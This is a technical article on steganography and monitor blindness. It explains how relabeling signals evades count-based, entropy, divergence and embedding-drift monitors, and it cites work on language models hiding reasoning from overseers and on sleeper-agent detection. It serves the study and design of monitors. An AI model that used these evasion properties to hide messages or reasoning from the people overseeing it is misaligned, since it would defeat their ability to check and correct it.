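# Which statistical monitors are blind to meaning-preserving relabeling of signals

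## Monitors, signals and relabeling: the background

A statistical monitor checks a stream of signals (words, symbols, network packets, the outputs of a program) for problems, using frequencies or similar summaries rather than the signals' meanings. Relabeling changes which signals carry which meanings, in a way the intended receiver can undo. Both are relevant when someone wants to communicate without a monitor detecting it, or to recognize a text that another person has reworded. Some monitors register a relabeling immediately, but others give the same readings with or without it. These monitors are blind to the relabeling, and no alarm threshold can make them detect it.

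### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who posed it in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, Willie. Encryption is no use to them because, in the version told in *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Willie throws both into solitary confinement as soon as he detects an encrypted message. They need steganography, which means hiding a message in an innocent-looking one so that its presence goes unnoticed. Alice is the sender, Bob the receiver and Willie the monitor. Willie knows their method but not the secret key they share. This assumption matters because it rules out failures that come only from not knowing the method, which are much easier to fix than blindness.

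According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison as something of a cover story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side worried about what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit. A covert channel is a means of sending information through something not meant to carry it.

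Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, works through the smallest case, in which every message has two ciphers that decrypt to it. The host country holds a key that decrypts every transmission, so it can check that the message is the agreed one. The transmitter sends one cipher for a 0 and the other for a 1. The host decrypts whichever arrives, finds the expected message and correctly concludes that nothing is hidden in it, because the extra bit is in the choice of cipher. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so it can tell which cipher was sent and read the bit. In Simmons's original design, a channel with r bits of protection against forgery keeps only r − l bits of protection when it carries l covert bits.

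*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same roles of sender, receiver and auditor to language models. The sender may be a model writing out its reasoning while an overseer checks the text. The receiver can be the same model, if it uses something in its own reasoning that the overseer cannot read.

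### What a monitor computes

In baseball, a catcher tells the pitcher what to throw by pointing fingers at the ground. In the usual scheme, according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Sign Stealing*, one finger means a fastball, two a curveball and three a changeup. An observer who knows nothing about pitching might tally 100 signs and get 60 ones, 30 twos and 10 threes (invented numbers). This tally is a histogram, a count of how often each signal occurred. Dividing each count by the total gives the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the observer keeps these frequencies as the record of a normal game, they become a reference distribution to compare later games with.

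To compare two distributions the observer needs a divergence, a number for how far one is from the other, zero when they are equal. A common choice is relative entropy. With P for the reference and Q for the new game, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the signals. Say the next game gives 10 ones, 30 twos and 60 threes. The twos contribute nothing, the ones contribute 0.6 · log₂ 6 and the threes 0.1 · log₂(1/6), for a total of about 1.29 bits. Relative entropy is not quite a distance, as Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, points out, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) can differ. But it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

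Two honest games almost never give identical tallies, so the divergence computed from their counts is usually somewhat above zero. The monitor therefore needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more relabelings but also flags more innocent catchers.

Counts summarize long texts poorly because most long texts occur only once. Many newer monitors use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network assigns to a word, sentence or image. Training tends to give inputs with similar uses nearby embeddings, as with "the train is late" and "the train is delayed". A monitor can average the embeddings of this week's messages and measure how far that average is from last month's. Such movement over time is called embedding drift. Embeddings partly reflect meaning, but an alarm based on drift is still statistical,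 because it depends on a distance and no step in the calculation identifies what any message was for.

### Three kinds of relabeling

Suppose the catcher and the pitcher agree before the game that one finger now means a changeup and three fingers a fastball. This secret codebook is one-to-one. It swaps each symbol for exactly one other or leaves it alone, so it is a permutation of the alphabet. The pitcher reverses it in his head. If the mix of pitches stays the same, the tally of signs goes from 60-30-10 to 10-30-60, and a monitor that compares histograms reports a difference of 1.29 bits instead of a value near zero. A monitor that keeps only the set of frequencies, without recording which sign had which, gets 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 both times. Entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a source is, depends only on that set, so it doesn't change either.

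Even the full histogram may not reveal a swap between two signals that are used about equally often. During the Second World War, servicemen overseas and their families exchanged cheap radiograms by picking numbers from a standard list of texts. *Censors Butt Out*, a news item in Time, reported that number 1 ("Letter received. Many thanks.") was the favorite, with 85 ("Son born") and 86 ("Daughter born") gaining on it. If every family had secretly swapped 85 and 86, the radio company's counts would hardly have changed, because boys and girls are born in nearly equal numbers. Swapping number 1 with a seldom-used greeting would have changed the counts a great deal.

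A sender can also hide a message in the choice among signals that share an open meaning, without changing that meaning. Simmons's paired ciphers work this way. The lyrics website Genius used the same method when it suspected Google of copying its pages. Language Log's *Morse code in straight vs. curly quotes* reproduces a news report that Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes in the same sequence for every song, so that they spelled "Red Handed" when read as dots and dashes. The words of the lyrics stayed the same. Whether a monitor detects such a choice depends on what it counts. Software that treats both apostrophes as one character produces the same histogram as before. If it counts them separately, it may find an unusual proportion of curly ones, unless the sender mixes the two about as often as ordinary typists do. In that case, only their order is left to examine.

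Paraphrase is a relabeling of text that any fluent reader understands without a codebook. Postal censors used it deliberately. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The two wordings mean the same thing to an ordinary reader, but apparently not to whoever sent that reply. The censor had used an open relabeling to disturb a secret one. The literature calls such a censor an active warden, one who alters the traffic as well as reading it. A statistical monitor on its own is passive, because it reads the traffic without altering it.

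### One invariance, two verdicts

A statistic is invariant to a change in the input if its value stays exactly the same. Whether that is good or bad depends on the monitor's purpose, and much confusion about "robust" detectors comes from not stating that purpose.

Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish the prisoners' problem from copyright marking. In the prisoners' problem, the attacker is the warden, who succeeds by noticing that a letter carries a hidden mark. In copyright marking, everybody may know that the marks are there, and the attacker succeeds by making them useless. A similar distinction applies to monitors. A monitor that looks for a hidden code needs a statistic that changes when the sender relabels signals, and it fails when the statistic stays the same. If the monitor instead looks for known content or a watermark (a mark that a publisher puts into a text to recognize it later),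 it needs a statistic that stays the same as long as the meaning does, and it fails when a paraphrase changes the statistic.

In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher was irritated by leaks of cabinet documents and apparently had the government's word processors encode each user's identity in the spacing between words. An investigator could trace a photocopied leak by measuring the spacing. This would fail if a newspaper set the text in its own type, which would keep the words and their meaning but change the spacing. An investigator who compared only the words would still recognize the newspaper's version, because his statistic doesn't depend on spacing. For the same reason, if he were the warden Willie, he would miss a message that a prisoner hid in the gaps between words.

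A monitor meant to search for both known content and codes must compute at least two statistics, because under the same relabeling the search for known content needs a statistic that stays the same, while the search for codes needs one that changes.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and chance

A monitor's detection rate is the share of relabeled or covert samples it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary samples it flags. Cachin treats Willie's task as a statistical test of whether a message is innocent or has something hidden in it. Willie can err by missing a hidden message or by accusing an innocent writer, and Cachin remarks that the false accusation usually gets less attention.

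In *Censorship*, the historian Irving (2024) describes a telegram from London to Basel that British staff flagged in late 1944 as a suspected coded message about a German town behind Allied lines. The pattern they had found in its vowels was real, but another censor had created it by accident while rewording the telegram to make it safe.

A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, and vice versa. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. If a monitor tested on 1,000 relabeled messages and 1,000 ordinary ones flags 900 of the relabeled and 20 of the ordinary, it has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it is clearly detecting some difference between them. If it flags 900 of each, it does no better than flagging 90% of messages at random.

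A blind monitor does no better than a coin flip at any threshold. A threshold flags the share of readings above it, and if readings have the same distribution with and without the relabeling, that share is the same in both cases. A low threshold might flag 900 readings in each case and a high one 20, so moving the threshold changes the number of alarms without helping to tell the two cases apart. A longer record would help a monitor whose detection and false-positive rates differ slightly, but not a blind one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) extends this idea from thresholds to every possible rule, defining a monitor as blind to an encoding when each detector built on what it observes has equal detection and false-positive rates. The definition requires equal rates, rather than a detection rate that is "no higher", because a detector that fires more often on ordinary messages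 than on encoded ones is also useful once someone reverses its verdicts.

Whether a monitor is blind always depends on the relabeling, and often on the mix of traffic as well. A clerk counting radiograms is nearly blind to a swap of 85 and 86 only while announcements of sons and daughters are about equally common. If families began announcing sons by letter instead, the swap would show in the counts. A monitor whose statistic is strictly invariant is blind whatever the traffic, because each message gives the same reading before and after the relabeling.

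### Proofs, experiments and cases

A proof can establish whether every detector of a given kind is blind at every threshold, including detectors that nobody has built. But the proof applies only to a model of the signals, and the model may be wrong. Cachin illustrates this limit with an example from his own work. A one-time pad, which is encryption with a random key as long as the message, turns any text into perfectly random bits. If innocent mail also consisted of random bits, the divergence would be zero and Willie, the warden, could only guess. Cachin then objects, "But no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that innocent mail consists of random bits, which is not true in any prison.

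In a controlled experiment, the researcher produces both the relabeled and the ordinary signals, and can therefore measure how often a monitor flags each. This can give good evidence that a monitor detects relabeling, but weaker evidence of blindness, because a detector that nobody tried might have told the two sets apart. Ordinary signals are harder to collect for language models. Anwar and colleagues observe that a reference set of harmless reasoning requires already knowing which reasoning is harmless, and that normal reasoning varies considerably between models. They quote a strangely worded passage from OpenAI's o3 and leave open whether it is an encoding or an innocent quirk. Their experiments avoid the problem by measuring how much more a message helps an agent that can decode it than one that cannot.

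Real cases are another source of evidence. The FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman* recounts how Dickinson, who owned a New York doll shop, wrote to Buenos Aires in 1942 about damaged dolls and a "doll hospital". The dolls stood for warships damaged at Pearl Harbor, and the hospital for a shipyard. Censors stopped one letter because its contents seemed unusual. Four more came back, marked "Address Unknown", to the women whose signatures Dickinson had forged. These also reached the FBI, which matched them to typewriters she had used. The FBI's account does not mention word counts. In a case like this, the sender has real stakes and the code has to get past real readers, conditions a laboratory can hardly reproduce. But it gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many such letters the censors let through. Nor can we calculate a false-alarm rate from the Basel telegram, which is one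 recorded false alarm among an unknown number of innocent telegrams.

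## Proofs about counts, entropies and divergences

Two propositions in Mahran's October 2026 paper show that whether a monitor is blind, in his sense, depends only on how it sorts the outputs it receives, so there is no need to check every detector that could be built on it. The same idea explains what each of the common statistics misses.

### Cells and how often they occur

Mahran's model groups outputs that a monitor cannot tell apart into a cell, where an output is whatever the monitor takes in as one input, such as a symbol, a packet or a whole reply. For example, "Train" and "train" share a cell if the monitor ignores capitalization. Anything the monitor computes from an output depends only on its cell, so two outputs in the same cell get the same verdict. An encoding is a rule that maps each output the sender would ordinarily produce to another output or to itself.

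For a given mix of ordinary outputs, the monitor is blind to an encoding exactly when each cell occurs as often with the encoding as without it. A detector can be described by the list of cells on which it raises an alarm. Its detection rate is the total frequency of those cells in encoded traffic, and its false-positive rate is their total frequency in ordinary traffic. If no cell's frequency changes, the two rates are equal for every detector. If some cell becomes more or less common, a detector that raises an alarm on that cell alone has unequal rates, so the monitor isn't blind.

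Blindness under every possible mix is a stronger condition, which holds exactly when the encoding keeps every output in its cell. If it does, the encoding never changes the monitor's readings, so the monitor is blind under any mix. For the converse, Mahran takes an encoding that moves some output s to a different cell, and considers a sender who always produces s. Ordinary traffic then falls entirely in the old cell and encoded traffic entirely in the new one, so a detector that fires on the new cell has a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. No real sender behaves like this, but one such mix is enough to show that the monitor is not blind under every mix.

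An encoding can meet the weaker condition, keeping each cell as common as before, without meeting the stronger one, keeping every output in its cell. In Mahran's example, two cells are equally common and the encoding maps every output in each cell to an output in the other. Both cells stay as common as before, so the monitor is blind to the exchange. Mahran considers this kind of hiding fragile because the mix of outputs drifts with time, topic and users, and the sender generally doesn't know which distribution the monitor measures against. An encoding that keeps every output in its cell stays hidden even if the mix drifts and the sender doesn't know that distribution.

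Both propositions extend to randomized encodings, including codes that match a distribution by using several signals for one meaning. But they only cover detectors that evaluate each output separately. If a sender uses one secret key for many outputs, the outputs may together show a pattern that no single output shows.

### Two swaps in a four-letter alphabet

Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with frequencies 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. A monitor that reads one letter at a time and distinguishes all four has four cells. If the sender swaps B and C, each B and C moves to a different cell, but the histogram stays the same because B and C are equally frequent. This is Mahran's balanced exchange, and no detector that reads single letters can register it.

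If the sender swaps A and D instead, the frequencies become 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4. A detector that flags every D now has a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. No other rule for single letters achieves a wider gap between the two rates, because this gap of 0.3 equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) defines that distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency, and points out that it equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, such as an alarm.

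For the same swap, relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0.4 · log₂ 4 + 0.1 · log₂(1/4) = 0.6 bits. In general, swapping two symbols with frequencies p and q gives (p − q) · log₂(p/q). Swapping A and B gives about 0.10 bits, and swapping B and D about 0.20 bits, although the total variation distance is 0.15 in both cases. Relative entropy depends on the ratio of the two frequencies as well as their difference, so when the difference is the same, swapping rarer symbols gives a larger value.

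Of the 23 ways to rearrange the four names, only the B–C swap leaves the histogram unchanged. A coarser monitor that counts B and C together, like software that treats straight and curly apostrophes as one character, is also blind to this swap. It has three cells, and the swap never moves a letter out of its cell. The monitor therefore stays blind to the swap even if B becomes far more common than C.

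### Statistics that keep no names

The entropy of the four-letter source is the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over the letters, about 1.86 bits. Swapping A and D puts the same four terms in a different order, so the sum stays at 1.86. The support size, the number of distinct symbols in use, stays at four.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws give the same symbol. Here it is 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.1² = 0.295, before and after the swap. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) explains that testers use it because it is lowest when all symbols are equally common (0.25 for four letters) and noticeably higher for any distribution far from uniform.

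All three statistics are label-invariant. They depend only on the set of frequencies, so none of the 23 rearrangements changes them. In Mahran's terms, the output is now a whole sample, and a cell of the entropy monitor holds all samples with the same entropy. A one-to-one relabeling never moves a sample out of its cell, so the monitor is blind to it whatever the traffic.

This requires the sender to use one code throughout the sample. If the sender switches from the old code to the A–D swap halfway through a sample, the frequencies average to 0.25 for every letter. Entropy then rises to 2 bits and collision probability falls to 0.25. An entropy monitor can therefore detect the switch, even though its readings are the same for samples taken entirely before or entirely after it.

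### Why a cleverer label-free statistic does not help

Computing several label-invariant statistics at once does not help detect a relabeling. A property of a distribution is label-invariant if relabeling the symbols never changes whether it holds, as with "the entropy is at least 1.5 bits". *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) shows that any test of such a property can work from the sample's fingerprint alone. The fingerprint records how many symbols occurred once, how many twice, and so on, and relabeling does not change these counts. *Distribution Testing Under the Parity Trace* (2023) describes the fingerprint as the "histogram of the histogram".

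A sample of twenty letters has eight As, five Bs, five Cs and two Ds. Its fingerprint records that one letter occurred twice, two occurred five times and one occurred eight times. Swapping A and D gives two As and eight Ds but leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

The proof starts with any test that works, even one that uses the symbols' names, and modifies it by randomly renaming the symbols in the sample first. The property holds for the renamed distribution exactly when it holds for the original, so the modified test is still right with probability at least 2/3 from the same number of samples. It also treats all labelings alike. Someone who has only the fingerprint, and not the real names, can therefore construct a sample that fits it, assign new names in a standard order, and run the modified test on that sample. The probability of accepting is the same as on the real sample.

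A relabeled sample has the same fingerprint as the original, so a monitor that sees only fingerprints cannot detect any one-to-one relabeling, however many statistics it derives from them. Batu and colleagues studied how many samples a test needs, where it is convenient that names don't matter, but this same property makes fingerprints unsuitable for a monitor that has to notice relabeling.

Batu and colleagues assume that every draw in a sample comes from the same distribution, but real traffic comes from many users with different habits. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) proves that the fingerprint still suffices when the samples come from different distributions, provided the test pools the samples and the question concerns the average of those distributions.

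*On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (Aamand, Narayanan et al., 2025) studies tests that must, with high probability, give the same result on two samples from one source. It proves that any such test of a label-invariant property can be modified to ignore labels and order without losing accuracy or needing more samples. With the same high probability, the modified test also gives the same result when the second sample comes from a relabeled version of the source. An auditor might want this stability, but it makes the test useless for detecting relabeling.

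Label-free tests can still answer substantial questions, such as whether a source uses all its symbols equally often. Batu and Canonne (2017), in *Generalized Uniformity Testing*, give a test for this that doesn't need to know what the symbols are. It compares the square of the collision probability with the probability that three draws all agree. The two are equal only for a source that is uniform on the symbols it uses. For the four-letter source they are about 0.087 and 0.096, so the test can show that the source isn't uniform.

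However, testing takes more samples when the symbols' names are unknown. For a fixed accuracy, testing for one known uniform distribution on n symbols takes on the order of √n samples, while testing for uniformity on an unknown set takes on the order of n^(2/3). With a million symbols, that is roughly 1,000 samples against 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

More informative sampling doesn't by itself recover the symbols' names either. Chakraborty and colleagues let a tester draw from any subset of symbols it chooses, which greatly reduces the number of draws needed. But their general algorithm for label-invariant properties approximates the true distribution only up to a permutation of the symbols. For the four-letter source, knowing the distribution exactly up to a permutation would leave twelve possible histograms, and swapping A and D turns one of them into another.

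### Distances to a stored reference

One remedy is to store a reference distribution with the names attached. Such a monitor reads 0 bits (apart from sampling noise) on ordinary four-letter traffic and 0.6 bits after the A–D swap. It remains blind to the B–C swap because B and C have equal probabilities in the reference. In general, a distance to a stored reference is blind to a permutation under every mix of traffic if and only if the permutation leaves the reference unchanged.

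This follows from a property of divergences themselves. Nielsen and Okamura (2026), in *Group invariance of f-divergences and the Fisher-Rao distance*, consider the family of divergences of the form

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · f( Q(x) / P(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give relative entropy, total variation distance, the Hellinger divergence and the chi-square divergence. Nielsen and Okamura prove that each of these keeps its value when the same transformation acts on both distributions. Their theorem also covers continuous cases, such as shifting or stretching a scale of measurement. For a finite alphabet the proof is a single remark: relabeling both distributions changes the order of the terms in the sum and nothing else.

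*An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018) lists the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of relative entropy, among the divergences with this property. The property does not depend on the formula above. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves it for any divergence that never increases when both distributions go through the same processing. Relabeling cannot increase such a divergence, and neither can undoing the relabeling, which restores the original value, so the divergence must stay the same.

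The sender may relabel the live traffic P while the reference R stays fixed. If the relabeling would leave R unchanged, applying it to P alone has the same effect as applying it to both, so the distance cannot change. If it would alter R, the distance for traffic that matched R rises from zero to a positive value.

A monitor that checks whether a source uses its symbols evenly measures the source's distance from the uniform distribution. Every permutation preserves the uniform distribution, so this monitor is as blind to relabeling as entropy is, even though it compares the source with a reference. Batu and colleagues show that the squared Euclidean distance from uniform equals the collision probability minus 1/n. For the four-letter source, this is 0.295 − 0.25 = 0.045 under any relabeling.

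A distance can fail to reveal a relabeling that is visible in the histogram. Suppose ordinary traffic drifts until B has a frequency of 0.30 and C of 0.20, while the stored reference still has 0.25 for both. The total variation distance is 0.05. If the sender swaps B and C, B falls to 0.20 and C rises to 0.30, but the distance is still 0.05. An analyst who knows about the drift will see from the histogram that the wrong letter has gained. An alarm based only on the distance will miss the swap, because the distance measures the size of the deviation and not its direction.

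Some distances, such as embedding distances, also account for how similar the symbols are. *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (Goldreich and Ron, 2023) treats each symbol as a long string and measures the distance between two distributions by how much probability must move to turn one into the other, weighted by the fraction of positions in which the strings differ. If A and D differ in 1% of their positions, swapping them gives a distance of 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, compared with a total variation distance of 0.3. If they differ in every position, the distance is the full 0.3. Swapping B and C gives a distance of zero however similar they are, because the swap leaves the distribution unchanged.

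### Two recent windows

Monitors commonly use either a fixed or a moving reference, and the choice determines how long evidence of a relabeling lasts. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, implements both. Its fixed-reference version compares each new batch with a set collected before the drift. Its moving-reference version compares the W items just before a point in the stream with the W items just after it, then moves both windows forward. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, treats the choice of reference window as part of a detector's basic design.

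Suppose the sender adopts the A–D swap at some moment and keeps it. With moving windows, the total variation distance starts to rise when the front window first contains letters in the new code, and it reaches 0.3 when the boundary between the windows coincides with the switch. Relative entropy peaks more sharply, at 0.6 bits, up from about 0.14 bits half a window earlier. Once both windows contain only the new code, the total variation distance is back at zero. Both windows have then gone through the same relabeling, so by the theorem of Nielsen and Okamura every reading has the distribution it would have had without the code. A monitor that starts after the switch therefore cannot detect the swap.

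The same holds for individual samples. For two samples, Batu and colleagues use a joint fingerprint, which records how many symbols occur i times in the first and j times in the second, for each i and j. Their example has the samples 5, 7, 3, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 3, 2, 6. The symbol 3 occurs twice in the first sample and once in the second, while 2 occurs twice in the second and not at all in the first. Swapping 2 and 3 in both samples exchanges these counts between the two symbols, so the joint fingerprint is unchanged. Swapping them only in the second sample changes the fingerprint, because 3 then occurs twice in each sample, which no symbol did in the original pair.

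A single stored window from before the switch keeps the A–D swap detectable indefinitely. If the operator later replaces that window with recent traffic, perhaps to get rid of false alarms from ordinary drift, the swap is no longer detectable because the new reference contains the code.

### Order

Every statistic so far ignores the order of the symbols. Most of the theory behind fingerprints assumes independent draws, whose order carries no information about their source, so ignoring it loses no information. In language, network traffic and most other real signals, the symbols are not independent, and their order does carry information about the source.

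The usual way to account for the order of symbols is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive symbols. "Katana" and "kanata" contain the same bigrams, or runs of two, in different orders (ka, at, ta, an and na in "katana"). A monitor that counts single letters or bigrams cannot distinguish these two strings, but one that counts trigrams can, since only "katana" contains "kat".

Esko Ukkonen conjectured, and Pavel Pevzner proved, that two strings with the same n-gram counts always differ by a series of two kinds of moves, as Kontorovich and Trachtenberg (2012) recount in *Efficiently decoding strings from their shingles*. In a transposition, two stretches of the string trade places, where each stretch lies between the same pair of (n−1)-grams. In "katana", "t" and "n" both lie between two As, so they can trade places. In a rotation, a string that begins and ends with the same (n−1)-gram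 is treated as a cycle and started from a different point. Longer n-grams repeat less often and so allow fewer moves. For random bits, Kontorovich and Trachtenberg cite work showing that n-grams of a length roughly logarithmic in the length of the string usually determine it.

Counting n-grams can also expose a swap of names that single-letter counts miss. Suppose the four-letter source emits D only directly after B, follows B with D 40% of the time, and otherwise chooses among A, B and C in their usual proportions. The letter frequencies are still 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. If the sender swaps B and C, the single-letter histogram doesn't change, but D now appears only after C. The frequency of the bigram BD falls from 0.1 to zero, the frequency of CD rises from zero to 0.1, and the total variation distance between the two bigram distributions is 0.2.

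Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next symbol is, on average, given the previous one. For this source it is about 1.63 bits, lower than the ordinary entropy of 1.86 because D is likely after B and never follows any other letter. A sender who shuffled the letters to carry a message in their order would break that connection, raising the conditional entropy to 1.86 bits without changing the letter counts. But if the sender swaps B and C, or any other letters, the conditional entropy remains at 1.63. The swap renames the bigrams but keeps their frequencies, just as it does with single letters for ordinary entropy.

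Longer n-grams don't always solve the problem. If swapping B and C leaves the frequency of every run of every length unchanged, no count distinguishes the two codes. Sons and daughters in wartime radiograms may have come close to being interchangeable in this way. To tell the codes apart, a monitor would need information from outside the stream, such as which families had actually had a son.

### When a second monitor adds anything

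By Mahran's join criterion, a monitor is worth adding to those already in place exactly when it separates some pair of outputs that all the others merge. This is because several monitors together can tell two outputs apart if at least one of them can. The join is the overlay of all the monitors' cells.

Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Adding more judges who read only the answer would not separate these pairs. A judge who reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into just two cells, but the two judges together separate all twenty. Mahran compares this with software testing, where engineers drop a test if the remaining ones already cover everything it checks.

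Entropy has the same value for a sample and its one-to-one relabeled copy, and so does collision probability, so running both cannot expose the relabeling. Running both can help with other questions, because two samples may have equal entropy but different collision probabilities. Adding a named reference histogram distinguishes the sample from its copy for the A–D swap, but the B–C swap requires adding a statistic that depends on context.

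The criterion doesn't guarantee that the gain will be used. Suppose each output is a pair of adjacent letters from the source that emits D only after B. One monitor keeps a histogram of the first letters and another of the second letters, and each is blind to the B–C swap. Their join consists of the sixteen bigrams, whose frequencies change under the swap. But an operator can detect that change only by matching the two monitors' readings pair by pair. If each monitor sends only its histogram to a dashboard, both histograms look normal and the swap goes unnoticed.

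The table lists the count-based statistics and the changes each one misses. The last column gives the smallest addition needed to detect at least some of them.

| Statistic | What leaves it unchanged | Smallest addition that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Support size, entropy, collision probability, or anything else computed from the fingerprint | Every one-to-one relabeling of the whole sample, and every reordering | A stored histogram with the names attached |
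| Distance to the uniform distribution | Every one-to-one relabeling, and every reordering | A reference in which the symbols differ in frequency |
| Distance to any other fixed reference | Relabelings that preserve the reference (the B–C swap), and every reordering | The direction of each deviation, if traffic has drifted; otherwise bigram counts |
| Divergence between two recent windows | Any one-to-one relabeling that both windows share | One stored window from before the change |
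| Named single-symbol counts | Every reordering, and swaps of equally common symbols | Bigram counts |
| Named n-gram counts | Transpositions and rotations around repeated (n−1)-grams, and relabelings that preserve every n-gram frequency | Longer n-grams, or outside information if the symbols are interchangeable in every context |
| Conditional entropy | Every one-to-one relabeling | A stored table of bigram frequencies with the names attached |

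## Embedding drift and moving windows: theorems and tests

An embedding monitor turns messages into vectors before comparing them. It can miss a relabeling because of the encoder, the way it summarizes the vectors, or the choice of windows to compare.

### From messages to an alarm

The encoder is the neural network that produces the vectors. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), users of an encoder treat the distance between two vectors as a proxy for how similar the texts are in meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

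*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor for models that misbehave only on a hidden cue. It encodes a set of safe responses as vectors of 384 numbers and averages them into a centroid c. A new response with vector e gets the drift score

d = 1 − cos(e, c).

The monitor calculates how many standard deviations this score is from the average for safe responses, and flags the response if the result exceeds a threshold. Since the score depends only on the angle between e and c, replacing a response with a quite different one at the same angle doesn't change the score. In 384 dimensions, many such replacements are possible.

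Other monitors test whole windows. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses customers who try to copy a language model by querying it many times. Each query may look plausible, so the detector tests whether a whole window of queries departs from a benign reference. Such a monitor has to summarize the window, and each summary has its own invariances.

### What each distance ignores

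Suppose a two-dimensional encoder places four stock messages at the corners of a square. Ordinary traffic uses the messages at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) half the time each. Under a secret code, the messages at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) carry those meanings instead. The total variation distance between the message histograms before and after the switch is 1, the largest possible.

The distance between mean vectors, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, is zero because both pairs of messages average to (0, 0). This distance cannot detect any change that keeps the mean the same.

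A monitor can also take the covariance matrix Σ into account, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI-written text, uses the Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the vectors:

W² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½ ).

Under the code, the two coordinates go from always equal to always opposite, so W rises to 2. But this distance does not detect any change that keeps both the mean and the covariance the same. For example, traffic that used all four corners equally often could move to four other messages, at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), which form the same square rotated by 45 degrees.

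The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one coordinate at a time. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max over x of | F_window(x) − F_reference(x) |,

where F(x) is the share of values no greater than x. As Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024), running this test feature by feature ignores changes in correlation. Under the code, each coordinate is still 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so D is zero for both. For the turned square, D is 0.25 for each coordinate.

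Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how close two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With x and x′ drawn from P, and y and y′ from Q,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Leong (2026) states in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that if the kernel is characteristic, as the Gaussian kernel is, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. MMD is therefore sensitive to every change in the distribution of vectors.

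Centered kernel alignment (CKA) answers a different question, which is whether two sets of vectors for the same inputs have the same internal geometry. An analyst might use it to compare a model's internal vectors before and after an update. If X and Y hold one vector per row, with the mean subtracted,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This depends on X only through XXᵀ, the table of products between its vectors. A rotation R turns X into XR, and since RRᵀ = I, the table stays the same: XR(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA is therefore blind to rotation. Renumbering the coordinates also leaves it unchanged, so coordinates have no names for CKA, just as letters have none for entropy.

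| Statistic | Secret code | Square turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance from mean and covariance | 2 | 0 |
| Largest KS statistic for a single coordinate | 0 | 0.25 |
| MMD² with σ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| CKA (1 means identical geometry) | 1 | 1 |

The code is itself a 90-degree rotation, so CKA gives a perfect score for both changes if each new vector is paired with the one it replaces.

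The guarantee for MMD doesn't cover the size of the reading. With σ = 10 instead of 1, the code gives an MMD² of only 0.0004, which could easily be lost in sampling noise. Monitors commonly set σ from the median distance between vectors and apply a permutation test to the reading. The test pools the two windows, then repeatedly shuffles which vectors belong to which window and recomputes MMD². The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD² at least as large as the real one.

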